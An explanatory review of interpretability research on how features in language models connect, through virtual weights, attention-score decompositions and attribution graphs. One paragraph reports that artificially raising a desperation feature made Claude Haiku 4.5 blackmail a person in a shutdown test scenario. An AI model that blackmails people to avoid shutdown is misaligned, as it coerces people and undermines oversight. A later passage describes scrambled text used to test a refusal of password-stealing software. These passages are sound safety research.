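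The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third adds up the sensitivity of every output feature to every input feature. The table of these sensitivities is called the Jacobian.

With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries for every token. The method is still practical because these autoencoders allow only $k$ features to be active at once. In the experiments $k$ was 32, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token could be nonzero. Training a pair on a small model took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary autoencoder.

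The resulting Jacobians had far fewer large entries than those of ordinary autoencoders, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. Farnik and colleagues found much less sparsity when they applied the method to a transformer with randomised weights. They call this finding preliminary, but it suggests that the sparse connections reflect something the model learned and not just the effect of the penalty.

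A derivative describes only small changes, so a feature with a derivative of zero could still have a large effect if a bigger change pushed a neuron past its threshold. Farnik and colleagues report that the MLP is approximately linear when described in terms of their features, so derivatives should be a reasonable guide to larger changes too. But their method computes a separate Jacobian for each token, and they have applied it to only one MLP layer at a time. A transcoder gives one fixed number for each pair of features and can connect features in any two layers, but it replaces the MLP with an approximation.

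Another option is to build networks with an MLP that is easier to analyze. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) studies the bilinear layer, which has the formula

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. There is no ReLU and so no threshold. Suppose the input is a sum of features, $x = \sum_i z_i d_i$. Then the layer's output along any direction $e$ is

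$$e \cdot g(x) = \sum_{i,j} B_{ij}\, z_i z_j, \qquad B_{ij} = \sum_a e_a\,(w_a \cdot d_i)(v_a \cdot d_j)$$

where $w_a$ and $v_a$ are the rows of $W$ and $V$. The number $B_{ij}$ is fixed by the weights and gives the exact joint effect of features $i$ and $j$. To add numbers on a circle, for example, a network has to compute $x_a x_b - y_a y_b$. A bilinear layer can do this with two such products, whereas it took an integral over hundreds of ReLUs to explain how an ordinary MLP does it.

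In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) simplify the sum further by writing the layer's computation for each output direction as a matrix and finding its eigenvectors $u_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. This turns the sum over pairs into a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_k \lambda_k (u_k \cdot x)^2$. If only a few of the $\lambda_k$ are large, a few squares describe most of the computation. They found interpretable structure of this kind in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling. They also report that bilinear layers perform competitively with standard ones. But the exact formula doesn't apply to a model already trained with another kind of MLP.

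### The number of pairs

Even a perfect formula for each connection leaves a very large number of connections. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small with 49,152 features in each of 12 layers, or 589,824 in all. There are 66 ways to choose an earlier and a later layer, and each has 49,152² pairs of features. The total is

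$$66 \times 49{,}152^2 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{11}$$

Someone who looked at one virtual weight per second would need about 5,000 years to look at them all. The count is even higher for exact pairwise interactions, because a bilinear layer with 49,152 input features has about 1.2 billion distinct products for each output feature.

GPT-2 Small has only about 120 million parameters. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million features and so hundreds of trillions of pairs of features.

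On any one token, most of these pairs do nothing. The GPT-2 dictionary has an average of 79 features active per token, which makes about 3,000 pairs at most. This is a good reason to study one prompt at a time. To explain the model's behavior across all prompts, researchers need a way to tell which of the 160 billion numbers matter, and the simplest method, keeping the largest ones, does not work well.

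### Interference weights

The three features from the introduction to superposition, stored in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, show why. If a later layer reads each feature along the direction in which an earlier layer wrote it, the virtual weight from each feature to itself is 1, and the weight to each of the others is −½. The −½ weights arise because three directions cannot all be perpendicular to one another in two dimensions, not because the task requires them.

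In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and then reproduce them. Of the network's 10,000 virtual weights, only the 100 that connect each feature to itself are useful. They call the other 9,900 interference weights. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

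In that network, a size cutoff could almost separate the useful weights from the interference weights. The team then gave a network a more complicated task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and useful connections between different features. The two kinds of weights now overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to describing a model's circuits across all inputs, though they describe the note as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

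These connections still affect the network's output whenever the source is active and the target can respond. One hypothesis is that they contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think it likely that alignment research can mostly ignore them, but are not fully convinced. A description of how a model handles ordinary text can probably leave out a connection between two features that never occur together in such text, but a guarantee about the worst possible input has to account for it, because that input may activate both features.

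Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found clearer evidence in a trained language model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which can be rewritten as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The weight connects an input token directly to an output token, so a faulty feature dictionary can't explain it.

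### Correcting for interference

If two features are never active together, a positive weight between them has no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues looked for such weights in an 18-layer language model, using about 150 million tokens and all the connections of 1,000 features. Even among the largest positive weights, those above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in the sample. Some of these pairs might be active together in other text, so the team calls the result suggestive.

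Their correction multiplies each virtual weight $V_{st}$ by a statistic of the two features' activations $a_s$ and $a_t$:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighting each token by the target's activation. A simpler version, which Dunefsky and colleagues also used, counts every token on which the target is active equally. For a feature that promotes the names of games, ranking connections by raw weight produced many that seemed unrelated. Ranking them by TWERA removed most of these and kept sensible ones, such as one with an "Ultimate frisbee" feature.

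One of the correction's two known flaws is that a large statistic can give a weak connection a high score. For example, a weight of 0.05 with a fraction of 8 scores 0.4, while a weight of 0.3 with a fraction of 1 scores 0.3, even though the second direct connection is six times stronger. Ameisen and colleagues found many tiny weights with high scores.

The other flaw is that TWERA can discard inhibitory connections that matter. In the citation example with a threshold of 2, the target is never active when "program code" is, so TWERA gives the connection between them a score of zero, even though it produces the exception to the rule. A correction based on features occurring together will tend to remove inhibitory connections like this one along with the interference.

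Turner and colleagues use two more direct measures. A weight's *helpfulness* is how much the model's loss rises on average when they remove the weight. Its *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to an output token with probability $p$, the effectiveness is

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\, p(1-p)\right]$$

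This is why a large weight can have very little effect. After "IN", other parts of the model push the probability of "utions" close to zero, which makes $p(1-p)$ close to zero too. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is therefore about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranked by effectiveness, "T" comes first and "E" second. For weights that lead to a feature, the team recalculates the feature's activation as if the weight were absent, so the measure also counts a source that keeps its target switched off.

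One of their features shows that a list of large weights can be badly misleading. The feature is active at line breaks in certain kinds of program code. Its largest positive direct inputs come from position in the text, but these are almost irrelevant because input about position also arrives through attention with the opposite sign, and the two nearly cancel. The most effective inputs are negative weights from other kinds of white space. Attention detects the surrounding code and increases the feature's input at both line breaks and other white space, while the negative weights keep the feature inactive everywhere except at line breaks. To work this out, the team had to combine several paths and compare them with the feature's threshold.

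Many of the weights were dispensable, since removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, from roughly 3.4. That still leaves about 100 million weights to describe a model with 2.9 million parameters. Keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, made performance much worse.

Ranking weights by helpfulness might work better. In a random sample, about 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness. But measuring helpfulness for every weight takes a lot of computation even in this tiny model, and removing many weights at once may have effects that testing them one by one would not predict. Turner and colleagues conclude that filtering out interference is necessary but not enough. They suspect that a description of the same model would need far fewer connections if it used different units, such as tokens grouped by language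 or part of speech.

### Predicting which features steer behaviour

A more modest use of virtual weights is to find out what a single feature does. Researchers usually describe a feature by the text that activates it and the tokens it promotes. In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of short reports that Anthropic published in May, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) ask whether it helps to add the later features to which it connects most strongly, ranked by TWERA. They test this by steering, which means artificially raising or lowering a feature's activation and watching the model's answer.

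In one example, two features both seem to represent "green". When the model is asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the second feature changes the answer from green to red, but suppressing the first has no effect. The first feature's downstream connections lead to features for colour codes, such as those in web pages. When the model is asked for the code for green, suppressing the first feature changes the answer from 00FF00, which is correct, to 0000FF, the code for blue.

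To test whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be the one, several times per group with the order varied. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

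| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| Activating text and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating text and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream connections therefore helped more than promoted tokens did, but even the best score, 0.355, is closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. In a group of four, it corresponds to an average rank of about 2.1, while guessing would give 2.5. The standard descriptions were also unlikely to do well, because the team picked features that looked alike by those descriptions. With only ten groups, the size of the improvement is uncertain, and the team asks readers to treat the work as preliminary.

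The method was also tried on several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally refuses to do so. Only one of the features had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others led to features about discussing it. Raising that feature made the model blackmail the person, but raising any of the others did not.

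## How pairs of features direct attention

Virtual weights leave out the influence that features have on later token positions through attention heads. Suppose a feature with direction $d_s$ has activation $z_s$ at an earlier position. Head $h$ then adds

$$\alpha^h z_s\, W_{OV}^h\, d_s$$

to the residual stream at the current position. The matrix $W_{OV}^h$ is the fixed transformation that the head applies to whatever it copies, and $\alpha^h$ is the head's attention weight from the current position to the earlier one. If we take $\alpha^h$ as given, the rest is as simple as a virtual weight. But $\alpha^h$ depends on the features at both positions, and explaining it is a separate problem.

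Many attribution graphs avoid the problem by treating the attention weights measured on a prompt as constants (see "Tracing a computation on a single prompt"). *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this leaves out. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answered B, and the graph had a direct edge from the "B" in the list to the answer "B". The edge is real, but it doesn't explain why the model copied from B rather than from A or C.

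### Expanding the attention score

A head gets its query and key by multiplying the residual stream vectors at the two positions, $x_q$ and $x_k$, by the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The score is their dot product:

$$s = (W_Q x_q)\cdot(W_K x_k) = x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k$$

(Most models also divide it by a constant.) Now write each vector as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, with bias $b$, plus the remaining error $\varepsilon$:

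$$x_q = \sum_i z_i d_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j z'_j d_j + b + \varepsilon_k$$

Substituting these sums into the score and multiplying out gives

$$s = \sum_{i,j} z_i z'_j\, M_{ij} + (\text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon), \qquad M_{ij} = d_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_j$$

$M_{ij}$ depends only on trained weights, as a virtual weight does. There is no threshold, so each term is the exact joint contribution of two features, as in a bilinear layer. With 80 active features at each position, a single score has 6,400 terms. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions, after "query" and "key", and list them by size.

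The other terms involve a bias or an error on at least one side. The term that combines the query-side bias with a key feature is easy to interpret because it raises or lowers the score of any position with that feature, whatever the current token is. The error terms remain unexplained because nobody has a label for what the autoencoder missed.

As an example, take a text that mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and a neighbour called Mary Ann, and ends with "Aunt Mary". At the last token, the features "Mary" and "name of an aunt or uncle" have activations 2 and 1. At "Sue", the features "token after Mary" and "name of an aunt or uncle" also have activations 2 and 1. At "Ann", only "token after Mary" is active, at 2. With invented values for $M_{ij}$, the scores are:

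| Query feature | Key feature | $M_{ij}$ | Contribution at "Sue" | Contribution at "Ann" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | Token after Mary | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Mary | Aunt or uncle | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Aunt or uncle | Token after Mary | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Aunt or uncle | Aunt or uncle | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Total | | | 5.2 | 4.2 |

Kamath and colleagues found a similar pattern in Haiku on a prompt about Aunt Mary Sue. "Mary" combined with "token after Mary", "name of an aunt or uncle" combined with itself, and the cross terms were weak. They call even this a dramatic oversimplification, because several other kinds of pairs also contributed.

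### Scores count only relative to one another

The softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k'}} = s_k - s_{k'}$$

In the example, the attention score for "Sue" is 1.0 higher than the score for "Ann", so "Sue" gets 73% of the attention and "Ann" gets 27% if no other position competes. The largest term in the table, 4.0, doesn't affect this preference because it is the same for both names, though it helps explain why both get more attention than the rest of the text. The preference for "Sue" comes from two smaller terms, 0.8 and 0.2, which a reader might skip in a list sorted by size.

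If the text also contains a position with a score of 7.2, the attention on "Sue" falls from 73% to 11%, although none of the terms for "Sue" have changed. To explain an attention weight, we therefore need the scores at the other positions too. Kamath and colleagues' method gives the terms at every position, including negative ones, but they note as a limitation that they have to look for the important inhibitory effects by hand.

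For the same reason, adding a constant to all the scores changes nothing. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated scores between all the features in a dictionary from the weights alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, the average scores were negative in almost every layer. Only the differences between scores affect the result, so these negative averages don't mean that features mostly repelled attention.

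Liu and Deng then applied a softmax to each query feature's scores and looked for features that gave over 95% of this simulated attention to ten key features. Removing such a feature on a real prompt changed attention in the relevant head far more than removing a comparable feature did, with median ratios from 43 to 2,161 across their tests. The fixed numbers are therefore a good guide to which features can affect attention, but a poorer guide to where a head will attend in a given text. In the simulation, single key features compete with one another, while in a text whole positions compete, each with many active features.

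### What constant attention had hidden

Explaining every head's scores would be of little use without knowing which heads matter for a given edge. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate *head loadings*, the amount each head contributes to an edge. This is hard when the two features are several layers apart, because information can travel between them by many routes, each through a different sequence of heads. If each layer has 12 heads and can also be bypassed, five layers allow $13^5$, or about 370,000, routes.

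They solve this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers, so that each edge passes through at most one head at a time. This loses the transcoder's linear connections through the MLP, so the influences they calculate there may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

With these tools, they returned to prompts that their earlier graphs had not explained. In one, Haiku reads about visits to Aunt Sally and, after a second "Aunt", predicts "Sally". This kind of repetition is known as induction, and here it takes two steps:

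1. At "Sally", some heads attend to the word before it, because query features for first names combine with key features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". They copy over the information that the previous token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally". They respond partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles.

To test the second step, the team removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally", without changing the information that the heads copied. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. To get this effect, they had to remove the features in 3% to 10% of all heads. When they held the attention of the other heads fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough, so they suspect that later heads make up for it when one head stops attending to "Sally".

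In the question about World War II, the heads behind the "B" edge responded to "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of the score came from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the features at option B and adding them at A or C changed the model's answer. But the team could not work out in detail how the "correct answer" features arise at "1945", because error terms obscured the inputs from other positions. The explanation covers how the model selects an option it has marked as correct, but much less of how it recognises the right year.

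In yes-or-no questions about the color of a banana, the model's conclusion drew on broadly similar features at "banana" whether the question said "yellow" or "red", but different heads carried the information. In *concordance heads*, the combination of yellow and banana raised the attention score and the combination of red and banana lowered it. In *discordance heads*, the signs were reversed. Concordance heads write "plausible property" into the residual stream, and discordance heads write "discordant statement". A graph that holds attention constant would show similar inputs leading to opposite conclusions without showing why. The researchers had expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

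Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one, only in the queries of these heads, changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$ also tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads, as expected if concordance heads respond to a match and discordance heads to a mismatch. This evidence does not depend on the dictionary. It is still unclear how wide a range of properties these heads can check.

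These case studies leave out the effect of position. For example, if a text mentions two aunts, the model should presumably attend more strongly to the more recent one, but the team did not study how. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key transformations according to position, so $M_{ij}$ is no longer a single number for each pair of features.

### Behaviours that span several heads

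A head's list of terms is harder to read if the head takes part in several unrelated behaviours or performs only part of each one. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with features that share neurons. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for it in an 18-layer language model. They reported the results in *Progress on Attention*, an informal note whose findings they compare to preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

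They trained a *multitoken transcoder*, which computes features at one position and moves them to others using a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Each feature has its own fixed weights. They then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same level of error, this version typically needed two to four times as many active features, and more of them linked seemingly unrelated tokens. The size of the gap and the increase in such features suggest that many behaviours span several heads, although a more restricted model was bound to do somewhat worse.

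Some may span layers as well. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the information that heads copy in layers 4 and 10 together, and compared it with a separate autoencoder for each layer. The joint one needed about half as many active features for the same error. (The section "Neurons and weight components as alternative units" describes a method that looks for weight components spanning several heads.)

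A multitoken transcoder shows what moves between positions, but it can't explain the attention patterns because it takes them from the original model. The group had first tried a more ambitious replacement layer, with many simple heads that compute their own attention. Some of the heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and the group could not fix the training problems.

### Sparse replacements for attention layers

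He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got further with a similar idea, called Lorsa. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, they replaced the 12 attention heads in each layer with about 6,000 new ones, trained to reproduce the original layer's output. Only 64 of the new heads are active on any token, and each can write in only one direction, much like a dictionary feature.

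About a quarter of the new heads correspond to behaviours spread over several original heads. One, which repeats the word "you" in familiar contexts, is split almost equally between two original heads. The method also recovers narrow functions in larger models. When Llama 3.1 8B processes "36+62=", three of the new heads respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

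One weakness is that the new heads do not have independent attention patterns. In Pythia, each group of 64 shares the same query and key matrices, so about 6,000 heads have only 96 distinct patterns. The training objective also compares only outputs, so it does not test whether a replacement attends to the same positions as the original for the same reasons. The team also tried to find new heads that work together across layers, as in the two steps behind "Aunt Sally", but its early attempts failed.

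Most of the new heads were also never active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to a mismatch between the random starting weights and the relatively few dimensions that attention outputs occupy. Starting the new heads within those dimensions sharply reduced the number of unused parameters.

In the conference version of the Lorsa paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report heads that perform induction on characters inside tokens, and an early success in making a whole toy transformer sparse. OpenMOSS, the group behind Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders, so that sparse units replace both the attention layers and the MLPs. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a public tool that draws graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion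 parameters. For each attention unit, the tool lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to the attention score.

Another approach is to train the model further so that its attention becomes sparse, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does with GPT-2. Across ten attribution graphs, accounting for 90% of the attribution then took on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. These simpler graphs describe the retrained model, which may not compute its answers in the same way as the original.

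### Whether single directions are the right units

The expansion into pairs treats each feature as one direction. Jermyn and colleagues tried to simplify the expansion by learning matched features, so that each query feature combines with exactly one key feature, but they could not reproduce a head's attention patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand features, all involved in induction, accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, no matter how many features they allowed. They came to suspect that pairs of single directions are too simple. Similarly, Lorsa's performance dropped when He and colleagues gave its queries and keys fewer dimensions.

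Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, measured how many dimensions attention heads use for some matches between queries and keys. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that place nine items in labelled boxes and then ask for the box that holds one of them, such as the jam. A head can find the box by the item's position in the list or by the item's identity. For each property, they averaged the products of query and key entries over cases in which the property matches, and subtracted the average over cases in which it doesn't. The difference isolates the dimensions used to match that property. Position usually took two or three dimensions, and identity nine or ten. A dictionary of single directions might split such a match into dozens of feature-pair terms that mean little individually.

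When the team swapped two boxes' keys in only the order dimensions or only the identity dimensions, some of the attention moved to the other box. Swapping the keys in both sets of dimensions moved most of it. Part of the score remained unexplained, and the method finds only properties that researchers think to test.

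## Tracing a computation on a single prompt

A model uses few of the possible connections between dictionary features on a single prompt, so researchers can trace which active features led to its next token, and through which connections. Most of the known examples of dictionary features working together in language models come from this approach.

### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, and treated the active features and the autoencoders' error terms as nodes in the model's computation.

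To find out which nodes matter, they compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The output they measured was $m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. A node's effect is the change in $m$ when the model reads "The teacher" but the node takes the value $a'$ that it has on "The teachers", instead of its own value $a$. Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every node, so they estimated it from the gradient:

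$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

Suppose a "plural noun" feature rises from 0 to 3 and the gradient is 0.4. The estimated effect is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which multiplies the odds of "are" over "is" by about 3.3. Two forward passes and one backward pass estimate the effect of every node at once. These estimates were too low in the earliest layers, so the team used a slower version that averages the gradient over ten points between the feature's two values.

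The circuit consists of the nodes and edges with large average effects across many sentence pairs. On subject-verb agreement tasks, fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while recovering half took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison overstates how well the features do, because some of the nodes are error terms, each a whole vector that nobody can interpret. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

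One circuit handles sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. Others detect the boundaries of the clause after the subject and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. The version studied had 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand, but it recovered only 21% of the model's performance.

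A list of relevant features can be useful even if nobody knows how they combine. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from text in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. They then removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task. On text where gender did not predict the profession, the classifier's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

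The two delivery-fee programs showed that we can't learn how features combine from average effects alone. Gradients through an MLP also describe only small changes. Ameisen and colleagues addressed both problems by studying one prompt at a time and replacing the MLPs with transcoders.

### Building an attribution graph

Their method begins with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which imitates all the MLP layers together. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

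$$z^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $z^{\ell}$ contains the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the approximation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

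Graphs from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) are shorter because each feature can write to many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps in which one Copenhagen feature activated the next. The CLT replaced the chain with features in the first layer. But if the original model does build up its representation of Copenhagen step by step, the shorter graph omits those steps (see "Testing whether a recovered graph is the network's algorithm").

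Replacing every MLP with the CLT gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model, the replacement model with the largest CLT, which had 10 million features, gave the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. The replacement model sometimes goes wrong because errors in early layers affect the inputs of later ones.

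To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between the CLT's output and the MLP's at each layer and token position, and add these differences back as error nodes. They also fix the attention weights, and the numbers by which the model rescales its activations before each layer, at their values on that prompt.

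The local replacement model now reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly. This is no evidence that the CLT works well, because the error nodes make up for whatever it misses. The match would be exact even if the CLT always output zero, since the error nodes would then supply everything the CLT was meant to reconstruct.

Fixing these values makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. If source feature $s$ has activation $z_s$, the edge from it to target feature $t$ has the weight

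$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top}\, J_{\ell}\; d_s^{\,\ell}$$

where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that the source writes to layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ describes how a change to the residual stream at the source's position and layer $\ell$ reaches the target. It adds up every route through the residual stream and attention heads, apart from those that pass through another MLP. A route through a single head $h$ contributes $\alpha^h W_{OV}^h$, the head's attention weight times its fixed transformation. If source and target are at the same position and no head is involved, the sum reduces to the virtual weight.

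Suppose a feature with activation 2 writes to two of the layers before a target feature. Per unit of activation, one write adds 0.3 to the target's input and the other adds 0.2, so the edge between the two features has a weight of $2 \times (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.0$. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Token embeddings and error nodes also have outgoing edges, but error nodes have no incoming ones, so the computation cannot be traced back past them.

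Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, the team takes the absolute value of each edge weight and rescales the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these rescaled weights, the total influence of each node on each other node is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths with two edges, and so on. For example, say an output gets half its input from a "Texas" feature and a tenth directly from the token "Dallas". If "Texas" gets three quarters of its input from "Dallas", the influence of "Dallas" on the output is $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.475$. Since the calculation ignores signs, two inputs that cancel each other out can both count as influential.

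By default, the team keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This leaves roughly one node in ten and one edge in 500. They measure what the graph loses with a *completeness score*, the share of the inputs to its nodes that comes from features still in the graph, weighted by each node's influence on the output. In one example, the score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

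The researchers then group features with similar roles into *supernodes*. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers treat them as one because only the word's first letter matters here, and all three lead to the same later features. They group features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

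Finally, researchers test the graph on the original model by changing a supernode's activations and seeing how this affects later features and the output. They usually reverse the sign of the activations instead of setting them to zero. They also keep the attention weights fixed, so the tests leave out any effect the change would have had on attention.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly. The graph contains both kinds of route:

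- Dallas → Texas → say Austin
- capital → say a capital → say Austin
- Dallas → say Austin

Each name stands for a supernode. The "say a capital" features promote the names of capitals in general, and the "say Austin" features promote the word "Austin". The "Texas" and "say a capital" supernodes also have edges directly to the output.

When the team inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features made "say a capital" less active but barely affected "Texas". When the team inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. These results suggest that the model computes the state and the kind of answer separately before combining them.

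The researchers then tested whether they could change which US state the model used. They made a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a "California" supernode where the first had "Texas". On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

The swap is better evidence than the inhibition tests, because suppressing features could disrupt an answer in many ways, while the swap had to produce one particular new answer. It shows that the later steps depend on which state the features represent, much as a line of code depends on the current value of a variable. For some places that aren't US states, the team had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer. The team suggests that these features fit less naturally into this circuit.

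The graph shows that "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". It does not show a general rule for finding capitals, and the model may have a separate set of connections for each state. The diagram also simplifies what the features do. One of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas, and a feature near the end of the model lowers the score of "Austin" when that word is likely to come next.

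### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and say that even these examples show only a small fraction of what the model does. Someone with practice could usually understand the main parts of a graph in one or two hours, not counting the tests that follow.

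This quarter and the replacement model's 50% match measure different things, and they come from different language models. The 50% measures how well the CLT can replace the MLPs. The local replacement model always reproduces the output, but its graph may still be uninformative.

Tracing can fail when too much of the computation passes through error nodes. Haiku refuses a request to write password-stealing software even when the text is scrambled with odd capitals and misspellings. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. An Alignment Forum post, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, argues that such black-box nodes defeat the purpose of looking for interpretable circuits, and that the errors may be irreducible. The CLT for Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%, compared with 11.5%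 for the 18-layer model.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. Across pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the original model. When they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, the results one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over the following layers, so short chains in a graph are more reliable than long ones.

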